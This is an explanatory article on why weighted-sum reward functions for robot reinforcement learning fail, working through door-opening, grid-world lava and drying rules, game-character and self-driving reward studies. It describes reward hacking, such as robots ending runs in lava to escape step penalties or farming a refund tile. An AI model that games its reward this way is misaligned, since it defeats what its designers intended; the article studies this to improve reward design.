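# Why hand-written reward functions for robot tasks with several requirements go wrong

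## What a composite reward function is

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot, or more often a simulation of it, takes an action, a rule called the reward function gives a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the sum of these numbers. For a task with one requirement, such as driving to a point on the floor, the reward function may be a single line of code. Most tasks have several requirements, and designers then usually write a composite reward function, which scores each requirement separately, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Training pushes this total up whatever it measures, so a robot can earn high reward in a way its designer did not intend, which engineers call reward hacking.

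Reward functions are still usually written as weighted sums. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares programs that use language models to help draft reward functions, describes most reward functions in Python as weighted sums.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model the robot's situation mathematically as a Markov decision process. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), a paper on learning rewards for robot manipulation, writes this process as five items: ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩.

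S is the set of states, each of which describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. In *ManiSkill* (2021), a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms, a state includes the angles of the robot's joints and the position of the object it has to move. A is the set of actions, such as a target speed for each joint. T gives the probability of each possible next state after the robot acts. R is the reward function, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

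"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward is normally Markov too, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

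G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

or, more briefly, the sum of γᵗrₜ. Here t is the number of steps the robot has taken when the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step adds 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, to the return. Training looks for the policy with the highest return on average, since chance may play a part in what happens.

### The weighted sum

A composite reward has the form

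r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a score for one aspect of the current step, such as the distance to a door handle, the force on the gripper, or whether the robot is standing on a forbidden tile (1 if it is, 0 if not). Each w is a fixed weight, negative for things the designer wants less of.

The return is a discounted sum of rewards, so it splits into the same weighted terms as the reward. If G₁ is the discounted total of f₁ over a trajectory, G₂ is that of f₂, and so on, then G = w₁G₁ + … + wₖGₖ. Training compares policies on this one figure, so a large enough gain on one score, if the robot can find one, always makes up for a loss on another. The weights determine how large that gain must be. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 1, gaining ten units of the second score offsets losing one unit of the first. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies,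 so only the ratios between weights matter.

A compact specimen comes from *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation* (2020), in which a robot arm learns to turn a handle and pull a door open. Its reward puts a weight of 10 on approaching the handle, 10 on turning it and 100 on moving the door. It subtracts 0.01 at every step and 0.001 times the contact force, and adds a bonus of 100 when the remaining angle falls below 5 degrees. (The equation as printed subtracts the earlier distance from the later one, which would pay the arm for moving away from the handle. Presumably that is a slip of the pen, but it shows how little it takes to turn a term upside down.)

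### Why designers do not simply reward success

The designer could instead give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which engineers call a sparse reward. It matches what the designer wants, and there are no weights to balance.

A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing outcomes, so if the first ten thousand attempts all return 0, it has no basis for improving the policy. In *ManiSkill*, the single-arm robot has 13 joints and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps. A robot that starts by moving those joints more or less at random will very rarely take hold of a cabinet door, swing it almost fully open and leave it at rest. *ManiSkill* describes learning from sparse rewards as very difficult, so it also provides a dense reward for every task, one that changes from step to step as the robot gets nearer to success. Adding rewards for partial progress in this way is called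 shaping.

Some tasks don't need shaping terms. Mu and colleagues left single-door cabinets out of their experiments because a robot can open them by kicking the side of the door, which it readily learns to do from the success signal alone. More generally, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off between completion flags, which may match the designer's intention but be too sparse to learn from efficiently, and shaping terms, which speed up learning but may bias the objective.

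Another reason dense rewards have many terms is that one number per step has to cover every part of the task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a humanoid that has to push a heavy object to a target. It must walk to the object, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly. Their software, which drafts rewards with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), still produces weighted sums, with one component for each subtask.

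Designers also have to start over with each task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, describe conventional reward design as a task-by-task effort in which people specify success criteria and shaping terms by hand. They survey 114 methods that instead use a reusable evaluator to judge the robot's behaviour against a description of the task. Per-task rewards are still used, however. In *SkillWeaver*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train simulated arms to pick, place, open and close, and they split each skill into specialised versions with their own rewards and success conditions.

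### A door-opening reward, term by term

Mu and colleagues reprint one dense reward in full, in order to argue against writing such things by hand. The task is OpenCabinetDoor, in which a mobile robot with one arm has to open a chosen door on a cabinet. The code comes from the successor to *ManiSkill*. In *ManiSkill2* (2023), an attempt succeeds if the door reaches at least 90% of its range and is at rest. That takes one sentence to say. The reward that trains a robot to do it has these parts:

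| Part of the reward | When it applies | What it adds at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from fingers to handle | always | −2 times the average distance |
| Position of the grip's centre | always | −1 to 0, best when the centre lies inside the handle |
| Angle of the gripper | always | −3 to 0, best at one of several preset grasps |
| Constant | always | −7 |
| Grip reached | fingers within 1 cm, centre inside the handle | +0.5 |
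| Door position | after the grip | 0 to 0.5 |
| Door speed | after the grip, until the door is open enough | 0 to 1.5 |
| Door open enough | after the grip | +3.5 |
| Door movement | after the grip, once the door is open enough | minus its speed and half its angular speed |
| Door at rest | after the grip, once the door is open enough | +1 |

When the gripper is perfectly positioned on the handle, the distance, position and angle terms are all 0. If the door is shut and motionless, the robot then receives −6.25 per step: −7 from the constant, 0.5 for the grip, and 0.25 from the speed term, which is positive even at a standstill because its scale starts at −0.1. If the door is nearly open enough and swinging at half a radian per second, the robot receives −4.5. If the door is open and at rest, it receives −1.5, the highest possible reward.

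The 3.5 for an open door is 2 plus 1.5, and the 1.5 is there only to compensate for the speed term. That term, worth up to 1.5, switches off once the door is open enough, so the programmers added the same amount back to smooth the change. *ManiSkill* explains that the reward in a later stage must always exceed the reward in an earlier one, or the robot may stay in an intermediate stage forever.

A function with switches is more than a plain sum, but it still fits the formula because a switch can go inside a score. For example, "door speed" can be defined to equal 0 until the robot has gripped the handle and 0 again once the door is open enough.

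Mu and colleagues count over 100 lines of code and 10 candidate terms in the function. The benchmark's developers spent over a month on it. For each term, the designer has to set between one and four numbers, such as a scaling factor or an upper or lower cut-off, which makes more than 20 in all. Hardly any of those numbers follow from the task. Nothing about cabinets determines that a wrong gripper angle should subtract up to 3 while the door's position adds at most 0.5. One programmer left a comment in the code wondering whether the lower bound of 0 on the position term was a problem. Mu and colleagues' alternative requires much less from the designer, who provides the success signal and two yes-or-no tests of whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open enough. An algorithm then learns the dense reward from successful and failed attempts.

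The door example also shows why the reward and the task metric need separate names. The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about. Here, it is the share of attempts that end with the door open and at rest. *ManiSkill* does not prescribe how the robot opens the door, so pulling it by its side counts as a success. The dense reward, however, gives no credit for the door's movement until the fingers are on the handle. A robot that pulls the door by its side could therefore do well on the metric and badly on the reward. In other tasks, the reverse can happen.

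### The charging robot

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that, unlike opening a cabinet door, is simple enough to work through by hand. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of tiles. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one, and if it steps in water, it must visit a brown tile before recharging. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same task on an eight-by-eight grid with a wind that sometimes pushes the robot down.

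The task is a useful example because its requirements differ in kind. Reaching the charger is a goal that the robot must achieve at some point, so a robot that has not reached it yet may still succeed. Lava is a hazard that the robot must never touch, and a single touch permanently violates that requirement.

Drying off is a conditional rule, one that applies only after some other event. A robot that has touched water must visit the drying tile before it charges. If it steps in the water again before charging, it must dry off again. Whether charging breaks the rule therefore depends on the robot's earlier path as well as its current tile and action.

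For arithmetic, a still simpler version will do, with invented numbers. Charging pays 10 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. Staying put earns 0, and so does an ordinary step. The robot always moves where it means to, and it has two routes to the charger:

| Route | Steps to the charger | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, on both maps | 4 | at step 2 |
| Detour, on the first map | 14 | none |
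| Detour, on the second map | 8 | none |

Touching lava damages the robot but does not end the run, so a robot that takes the shortcut still reaches the goal and collects the reward of 10. The composite reward for the goal and the hazard is r = 10 × f(charge) − w × f(lava), where each f is 1 when its event happens and 0 otherwise, and w is the lava penalty, which the designer has to choose. Either map can also include water and a drying tile when the conditional rule is relevant.

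The designer can also describe the same task without weights, using a declarative specification that states which trajectories are acceptable and is separate from the signal that trains the robot. In their 2018 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a specification as a set of trajectories of some fixed length. A trajectory scores 1 if it belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. To combine two requirements, the designer keeps only the trajectories that satisfy both, so success on one cannot make up for failure on the other. On the small map, the detour is acceptable and the shortcut is not, regardless of the discount factor or the length of the detour. However, this kind of specification does not rank the acceptable trajectories. Unless the designer adds a deadline, a robot that wanders for a hundred steps before charging satisfies it as fully as one that goes directly. An algorithm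 also has to derive the training signal from the specification, so the designer first has to write it in a form the algorithm can use, such as limits on measured costs (a constrained Markov decision process) or formulas built from words like "always" and "eventually" (temporal logic).

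## Weighing a hazard against a goal with fixed numbers

In the charging robot's reward, 10 × f(charge) − w × f(lava), the designer has to choose the lava penalty w. The robot will enter the lava whenever the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty. The penalty and the reward for charging both shrink with delay, and the robot reaches the lava and the charger at different steps. The value of w needed to keep the robot out of the lava therefore depends on distances on the map, which have no bearing on how much damage lava does.

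### The same penalty on two maps

On the shortcut, the robot touches lava at step 2, which costs p × 0.9², or 0.81p. It charges at step 4, which earns 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.561. Its return is 6.561 − 0.81p. The 14-step detour avoids the lava and earns 10 × 0.9¹⁴, or 2.288. The detour has the higher return if

2.288 > 6.561 − 0.81p

0.81p > 4.273

p > 5.28

On the other map, the detour takes 8 steps and earns 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.305. The same calculation gives p > (6.561 − 4.305) / 0.81 = 2.79.

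Suppose the designer sets p = 4. The shortcut then returns 6.561 − 3.24, or 3.321. The 8-step detour earns more than that, so on that map the robot goes around the lava. The 14-step detour earns less, so on the other map the robot walks through the lava, even though it does the same damage on both maps. A designer who tested the robot only on the 8-step map would see it avoid lava on every run and have no reason to expect trouble elsewhere.

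The threshold also changes with the other numbers in the reward function. If the designer doubles the reward for charging to 20, perhaps to speed up learning, the threshold on the 14-step map doubles to 10.55, and a penalty of 6, which used to be enough, is now too small. If the lava on the shortcut lies one step later, the threshold rises by a ninth, because the penalty then counts for less.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues produced a similar failure with a reward that was learned rather than hand-written. They took their version of the recharging task, left out the water and the drying tiles, and applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. The method could assign values to being on lava, being on a charger and being wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, the path with the highest return under the learned reward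 avoided the lava and reached a charger. The researchers then removed the charging tile in the top left corner without changing the reward or the discount factor. An acceptable path to a charger still existed, but the path with the highest return now went through lava.

The low discount factor probably explains much of this. At 0.69, reaching the charger by a safe route ten steps longer is worth only 2.4% as much, compared with 35% at 0.9. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that other discount factors would avoid the lava, but they object that somebody would have to notice the problem and find one, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. Their single example on a small grid can't establish how often such failures happen. It does show that a reward can fit the demonstrations and still fail when one tile disappears, so a designer who learns the weights from good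 behaviour still has to account for the map.

### When the safe route carries some risk

So far, the designer could solve the problem by setting the penalty high, since any value above 5.28 works on both maps. This is no longer true if the detour is also slightly dangerous.

Suppose that, at step 2 of the 14-step detour, wind blows the robot into lava with probability q. The robot then carries on and charges at step 14 as before. The detour's average return is 2.288 − 0.81qp, and it now has to beat two alternatives. One is the shortcut:

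2.288 − 0.81qp > 6.561 − 0.81p, so p > 5.28 / (1 − q)

The other is staying put, which earns 0:

2.288 − 0.81qp > 0, so p < 2.82 / q

If p is too low, the robot takes the shortcut, and if p is too high, it never sets out. Stronger wind squeezes the range from both ends:

| Chance q that wind blows the robot into lava | p must be above | p must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.86 | 28.2 |
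| 0.2 | 6.59 | 14.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.54 | 9.41 |
| 0.34 | 7.99 | 8.31 |
| 0.4 | 8.79 | 7.06 |

In the last row the lower limit is above the upper one, so no penalty makes the robot choose the detour. The two limits meet at q = 0.349. With q = 0.4 and p = 8, the shortcut returns 0.08, staying put returns 0 and the detour returns −0.30, so the robot takes the shortcut and is certain to touch lava. With p = 9, the shortcut returns −0.73, the detour returns −0.63 and staying put still returns 0, so the robot doesn't move. At some penalty between 8 and 9, the robot switches directly from taking the shortcut to staying put.

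Even below that point, a designer who doesn't know how strong the wind is can easily choose a penalty that doesn't work. Penalties of 6 and 20 are both fine at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.2 the robot goes through the lava with a penalty of 6 and doesn't move at all with a penalty of 20.

### Options below the line

The disappearing window is an example of a general fact about weighted sums. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the discounted amount of lava on the horizontal axis and the discounted reward from charging on the vertical axis. Staying put is at (0, 0), the shortcut is at (0.81, 6.561), and the detour, with q = 0.4, is at (0.324, 2.288). None of the three has both less lava and more reward than another, so all of them are on the trade-off curve, the set of options a designer might reasonably want depending on how much the lava matters.

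A straight line from staying put to the shortcut has a height of 2.624 at 0.324 units of lava, so the detour lies below it. No value of p can give a point below this line the highest score.

A robot could flip a biased coin before each run, taking the shortcut 40% of the time and staying put the other 60%. On average it would collect 0.324 units of lava, the same as the detour, and 2.624 from charging, which is 0.34 more than the detour. Its average total is therefore 0.34 higher than the detour's, whatever p is. That total is itself an average of the totals for the shortcut and for staying put, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. For any p, then, at least one of those two options beats the detour, and changing p only changes which one.

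The lava argument holds for any two scores, any fixed weights and any option that lies below the line joining two others. With three or more scores, a flat surface through several options takes the place of the line.

Most designers would want the detour rather than the coin-flipper, and they would be right, since the task is to recharge. Both touch lava on 40% of runs, but the detour gets the robot charged on every run and the coin-flipper on only 40%. A defender of weighted sums might say that the coin-flipper is better if only the averages matter, because it has the same amount of lava and more discounted reward. But those averages leave out how often the robot gets charged.

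The discount factor causes the problem in this example, because it makes charging at step 4 worth almost three times as much as charging at step 14. The detour lies above the line only if q is below 0.9¹⁰, where 10 is the number of extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and at q = 0.4 any penalty between 1.56 and 22.2 would make the robot take the detour. A designer could therefore fix the problem by raising the discount factor, but they would first have to connect it to the robot's refusal to leave its starting tile, and the lava penalty looks like the obvious number to change.

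A smaller difficulty arises with options that lie exactly on the line. Suppose the wind is weak (q = 0.1) and the designer would accept lava on 20% of runs in exchange for charging sooner. Taking the shortcut on one run in nine and the detour on the rest gives exactly that rate. At p = 5.86, the shortcut, the detour and every mixture of them have the same return, so the reward doesn't favour the mixture the designer wants. If p is slightly higher, the robot always takes the detour, and if it is slightly lower, it always takes the shortcut.

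### Several penalties at once

With one hazard and three routes, a designer can work out the acceptable range of weights with simple arithmetic. A real task has far more possible policies, and nobody knows their returns beforehand, so designers try different weights and see what the robot does. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly this trial and error becomes impractical as the number of requirements grows.

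They did the work during internships at Ubisoft La Forge, a research group at the video game company, with a simulated game character rather than a robot. The task is a close cousin of the charging robot's. The character has to cross an arena to a goal tile while meeting up to three requirements:

- it looks at a marker at least 90% of the time
- it stays out of lava at least 99% of the time
- it avoids running out of energy at least 99% of the time.

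The character earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run. A small shaping reward guides it towards the goal. Each requirement has its own weight, and the reward function subtracts that weight at every step where the character breaks the requirement.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained a separate character with each combination for 3 million steps, then tested each character on 1,000 runs.

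| Requirements | Weight settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | all meet the requirement, and many also do well at reaching the goal |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 meet both requirements and do well at reaching the goal |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | none meets all three requirements and does well at reaching the goal |

The marker is easy because the character can look at it while walking, so the penalty hardly interferes with the goal. Lava is harder because it lies in the way. Most of the 49 settings produced a character that either spent too much time in lava or navigated badly, just as the charging robot goes wrong on either side of its window. The two settings that worked were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. The larger weight is twenty times the smaller in the first and four times in the second, so designers have no simple ratio to remember.

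Penalties applied at every step also add up. Roy and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.9 for this arena. At a weight of 0.1, the smallest on the grid, a character that breaks a rule forever loses up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, which equals the full reward for reaching the goal.

Finding no working weights among the 343 settings doesn't prove that none exist. Each setting had only one training run, so bad luck may have ruined some good ones. The grid is also coarse. Its seven values between 0.1 and 10 differ on average by a factor of about 2.2 from one to the next, while the charging robot's window at q = 0.3 runs from 7.54 to 9.41, a factor of only 1.25, so a search like this one could miss a window that narrow.

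Short training may also have contributed to the failures. Roy and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the weights during training, met these three requirements and two others in the same arena, so the task is possible, but its runs lasted 10 million steps. Some of the 343 characters might have met the requirements with as much training.

Still, whatever the reason the search failed, its 343 runs took just over a billion simulated steps and yielded nothing usable. With five requirements, the same grid would need 16,807 runs. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would help somewhat. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, concludes that specifying rewards has no universal solution and that designers have to choose their tools for each application.

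### The price of a crash in published driving rewards

Researchers who publish a reward function presumably chose weights that gave them a policy they liked. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) checked how heavily such rewards penalize a collision. They reviewed 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten closely. They had to write to nine of the ten research teams for details missing from the publications. For nine of the ten rewards, they could estimate the return of three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

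Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return for driving to a certain crash than for staying parked, though anyone would rather leave the car parked.

The arithmetic resembles that of the shortcut through the lava. In CIRL, one of the seven, the car gains points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second, so driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h earns 18,000 points. The car loses 100 points for hitting another vehicle, and one second in the opposite lane takes off another 1,000. The car that crashes therefore ends up with 16,900 points, and the parked car with 0. At 60 km/h, the car makes up the collision penalty in less than two tenths of a second, though 100 may look severe in a list of weights. Another of the seven also scores the crashing car higher, but mainly because it penalizes the parked car heavily. The parked car loses 3,711 points, mostly for failing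 to match its target speed, while the crashing car gains 175.

For the two rewards that rank parking above a certain crash, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash they tolerate. The method comes from utility theory. Let s be the share of drives that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of s at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

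G(parked) = s × G(success) + (1 − s) × G(crash)

A reward for crossing road junctions makes a convenient example. It subtracts 0.01 at every step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10, or −10.1. A parked car sits through the time limit of 100 steps and returns −1. The equation becomes

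−1 = 0.8s − 10.1(1 − s)

which gives s = 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.835. At that point the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long and the crash comes after 10, so the car drives about 0.11 kilometres per collision. If it manages any more than that, the reward ranks driving above staying parked.

The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive that steers a car through crowds, is stricter and demands 1.02 kilometres per collision. (The return of −515.71 printed for its crash leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Putting it back gives about −2,342, which is the figure that leads to 1.02.)

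Knox and colleagues compared these distances with American crash statistics. None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimate those drivers do would be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward.

For these figures, Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 kilometre where they couldn't work out the real length. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the researchers they reviewed discounted rewards in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which doesn't require the caution of ordinary driving. But no plausible change in route length would close a 2,000-fold gap. The study shows that the rewards gave the cars little reason to avoid crashes beyond a very low standard of safety. It tested the rewards and not trained cars, so it doesn't show that the cars crashed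 as often as their rewards would allow.

The charging robot also has an indifference point, which appears in the table of wind strengths. At p = 28.2, the robot is indifferent between staying put and taking a detour with a 10% chance of ending up in lava. Any penalty on a hazard implies a tolerance for risk, even if the designer never calculates it.

### Making the penalty very large

If the penalty for crashing is too small, the natural fix is to raise it until no gain could outweigh a crash. This provably works for some problems.

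*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, there is a finite penalty threshold above which every policy with the highest return is safe and is also the best of all the policies that never fail. The threshold depends on the reward function, the discount rate and the longest time that can pass before an unsafe situation turns into a failure. The result also holds, with a higher threshold, for failures that don't end the run, as with the charging robot's lava.

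*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a related argument. It assumes that a robot that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. A robot that always stays in safe states earns at least r/(1 − γ), where r is the smallest reward it can get in one step. The designer makes C large enough that any path to an unsafe state earns less than this, even in the best case. The best policy then always takes safe actions.

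Without wind, this holds for the charging robot. Lengthening the detour raises the threshold for p, but never above 8.1, because at that penalty the shortcut earns nothing and staying put is as good. Any penalty above 8.1 therefore keeps the robot off this shortcut, however long the detour, and the robot still walks to the charger because the detour carries no penalty. A penalty of 1,000 works as well as a penalty of 9. The reply is therefore correct for a hazard that the robot can avoid with certainty, and the robot failed at p = 4 only because the penalty was too low.

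With wind, the same penalty of 1,000 stops the robot from setting out. At q = 0.1, the detour returns 2.288 − 81, or about −79, while staying put returns 0. The robot would set out only if the chance of lava were below 0.28%.

The theorems still hold here, because a robot that never moves never touches lava. A very large penalty enforces the rule "never take any risk of touching lava", and when every route to the charger has some risk, the robot can obey that rule only by not charging. If the designer wants the rule to be that strict, the robot is behaving correctly. A designer who would accept the robot touching lava on one run in ten in order to get it charged needs a penalty between 5.86 and 28.2, and can find that range only by knowing the routes and the wind.

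The argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* compares an unsafe action with a safe one, defined as an action certain to lead to another safe state. If the wind also reached the starting tile, the robot would have no safe action, so the argument would not apply.

A designer can borrow another idea from that paper and make lava end the run during training, even if the real robot could carry on. The shortcut then never reaches the charger, so the robot has no reward to weigh against the damage. Even at q = 0.4, where no penalty worked before, any penalty below 4.24 now leads the robot to take the detour.

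Roy and colleagues point out, however, that penalties can teach an agent to finish a run as soon as possible. Suppose the designer wants a faster robot and subtracts 1 from its reward for every step, including steps spent standing still. With no wind, the 14-step detour then returns −4.65. Walking into the lava at step 2 returns −1.71 − 0.81p, which is better if p is below 3.63. In that case, the robot would head for the lava because ending the run stops the step penalties.

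Large penalties also cause problems while the robot is still learning. Early in training, its own mistakes often push it into hazards, as a strong wind would. Knox and colleagues discuss this as an argument for small collision penalties. If the penalty is too large, the robot may learn never to move, which is the right choice given how dangerously it currently drives. It then gets no practice, so it doesn't improve.

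Knox and colleagues don't think the need to get a beginner moving justifies the low collision penalties they found. A skilled driver can tolerate a higher penalty than a clumsy one, so a penalty chosen for a beginner will be too low by the end of training. Likewise, the charging robot's penalty can go up to 28.2 at q = 0.1 and up to 282 at q = 0.01. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the driving improves, until it reflects how bad a collision really is.

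That would get a learner past the stage where it avoids moving, but the designer still has to know the final value. A suitable value usually exists if practice can cure the robot's clumsiness. None exists if the wind stays above q = 0.35 on the 14-step map, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a robot that survives the lava.

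## Rules that depend on what happened earlier

The robot breaks the lava rule on a particular tile, so the reward function can subtract the penalty there. A penalty for charging before drying off is harder to place, because nothing about the charger shows whether the robot is wet.

### Two histories, one charger

Suppose one robot walks to the charger in four steps over dry floor. A second robot steps in water at step 1, then joins the first robot's path and also reaches the charger at step 4. Only the first robot has obeyed the rule, but both made the same last move, from the same tile onto the charger. A Markov reward does not depend on earlier history, so if the state is just the robot's position, both robots get the same reward or penalty for charging.

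Their returns can still differ, because the second robot stood in water and the reward function can assign a value to that. The obvious next step is to penalize standing in water.

### Penalties for getting wet

Put water where the lava was on the first map, at step 2 of the shortcut, and add a drying tile that takes two extra steps to visit. With a penalty of c for touching water, the robot has three ways to charge:

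| Route | Steps | Obeys the rule | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, charging wet | 4 | no | 6.561 − 0.81c |
| Shortcut with a visit to the drying tile | 6 | yes | 5.314 − 0.81c |
| Detour over dry floor | 14 | yes | 2.288 |

The designer wants the six-step route, the quickest one that obeys the rule. But on that route the robot incurs the same penalty as on the four-step route and charges later, so the return is always 1.247 lower, and no value of c makes the robot dry off before charging. It charges wet if c is below 5.28, and above that it takes the long detour, as it did with lava, although the rule allows it to get wet.

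Once the robot is wet, that penalty is in the past and can't affect what it does next. A penalty for every step the robot spends wet does continue, provided something tells the reward function that the robot is wet. Suppose a wet robot is 5 steps from the charger, and drying off first adds 6 steps. The result depends on where the drying tile is:

- If the tile is 3 steps from the robot and 8 from the charger, drying off means 3 wet steps and going straight to the charger means 5. A penalty above 2.22 per wet step makes the robot dry off.
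- If the tile is 8 steps from the robot and 3 from the charger, drying off means 8 wet steps and going straight still means 5. Charging ends the run and the penalties with it, so raising the penalty makes charging wet more attractive.

Even on the first layout, the wet robot's best return with a penalty of 2.22 is about −2.3. A dry robot that can reach the charger only through water would therefore stay where it is.

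The rule forbids charging while wet but allows either one alone. A reward function that adds one term for being wet and one for charging has no term for doing both at once.

A designer could also refund the water penalty at the drying tile, but a dry robot can collect the refund too. If the refund is 5, a robot that steps on and off the tile collects it every second step. Counted from the first visit, the discounted total is 5 / (1 − 0.9²) = 26.3, while charging is worth only 10.

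### A task that no Markov reward captures

Choosing different rewards for the tiles would not help. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks, even a designer who knows which policies are acceptable cannot find a Markov reward that gives those policies the highest return and every other policy a lower one.

Their main example has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. A policy is acceptable if it chooses different actions in the two states. Consider a robot that acts once on the left and then once on the right. Let x₁ and x₂ be the discounted rewards for actions 1 and 2 on the left, and let y₁ and y₂ be the discounted rewards for the same actions on the right.

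| Action on the left | Action on the right | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | x₁ + y₂ |
| 2 | 1 | yes | x₂ + y₁ |
| 1 | 1 | no | x₁ + y₁ |
| 2 | 2 | no | x₂ + y₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable returns can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for best, all four tie. Abel and colleagues add that it doesn't help to change the discount factor or how actions lead from one state to the other.

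The charging robot's task follows the same pattern. Suppose a dry path and a wet path reach the same junction in the same number of steps, and from there the robot can go straight to the charger or visit the drying tile first. The designer wants it to go straight to the charger if it took the dry path and to dry off first if it took the wet one. The right choice at the junction depends on the earlier choice of path, and a sum of separate rewards for the two choices can't express that.

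A less demanding designer might only want the forbidden combination, getting wet and then going straight to the charger, to rank last. Abel and colleagues show that a Markov reward can do this in their example if the three acceptable policies needn't tie. For the robot, visiting the drying tile has to earn more than going straight to the charger. Since the reward can't depend on how the robot reached the junction, this is also true when the robot is dry, so it obeys the rule by visiting the drying tile every time. That may be good enough if the tile is close to the route.

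Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each variation they tried. In nearly every variation, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But designers don't pick tasks at random, so these figures don't measure how often the problem arises in practice.

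Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, which a designer who has to train a robot by trial and error seldom has. (Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem as though every finite environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong. With one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or make them tie, which covers every case.)

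### One bit of memory

The designer can solve the problem by adding one bit of memory, "wet", to the state. Stepping in water sets it to 1, stepping on the drying tile sets it to 0, and other steps leave it unchanged. Charging wet and charging dry now happen in different states, so the reward function can penalize only the first:

r = 10 × f(charge) − p × f(charge while wet)

This reward is Markov again, because the bit is part of the state. The policy needs the bit as well, because at the junction a wet robot should turn towards the drying tile and a dry one towards the charger. A policy that receives only the position has to treat them alike.

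The designer still has to choose p. For the wet robot 5 steps from the charger, going straight returns (10 − p) × 0.9⁵ and drying off first returns 10 × 0.9¹¹. Drying off is better if

p > 10(1 − 0.9⁶) = 4.69

The distance to the charger doesn't affect the required penalty p, because the reward and the penalty arrive at the same step, but the length of the extra trip does. If drying off adds 2 steps, p must exceed 1.90, and if it adds 20, p must exceed 8.78. A penalty of 10 is enough however many steps drying off adds, because charging wet then earns nothing.

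The weight also depends on the other rules. Suppose wind has a 20% chance of blowing the robot into lava 3 steps into the trip to the drying tile, and the penalty for touching lava is 8. The threshold for p then rises from 4.69 to 6.66. The wet bit turns the conditional rule into an ordinary hazard, "charging while wet", and choosing its weight involves the same questions as choosing the weight for lava.

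Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say this rule needs two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has already charged while wet. They judge whole runs, so a violation must be remembered until the end. In the simpler version here, charging ends the run, so one bit is enough.

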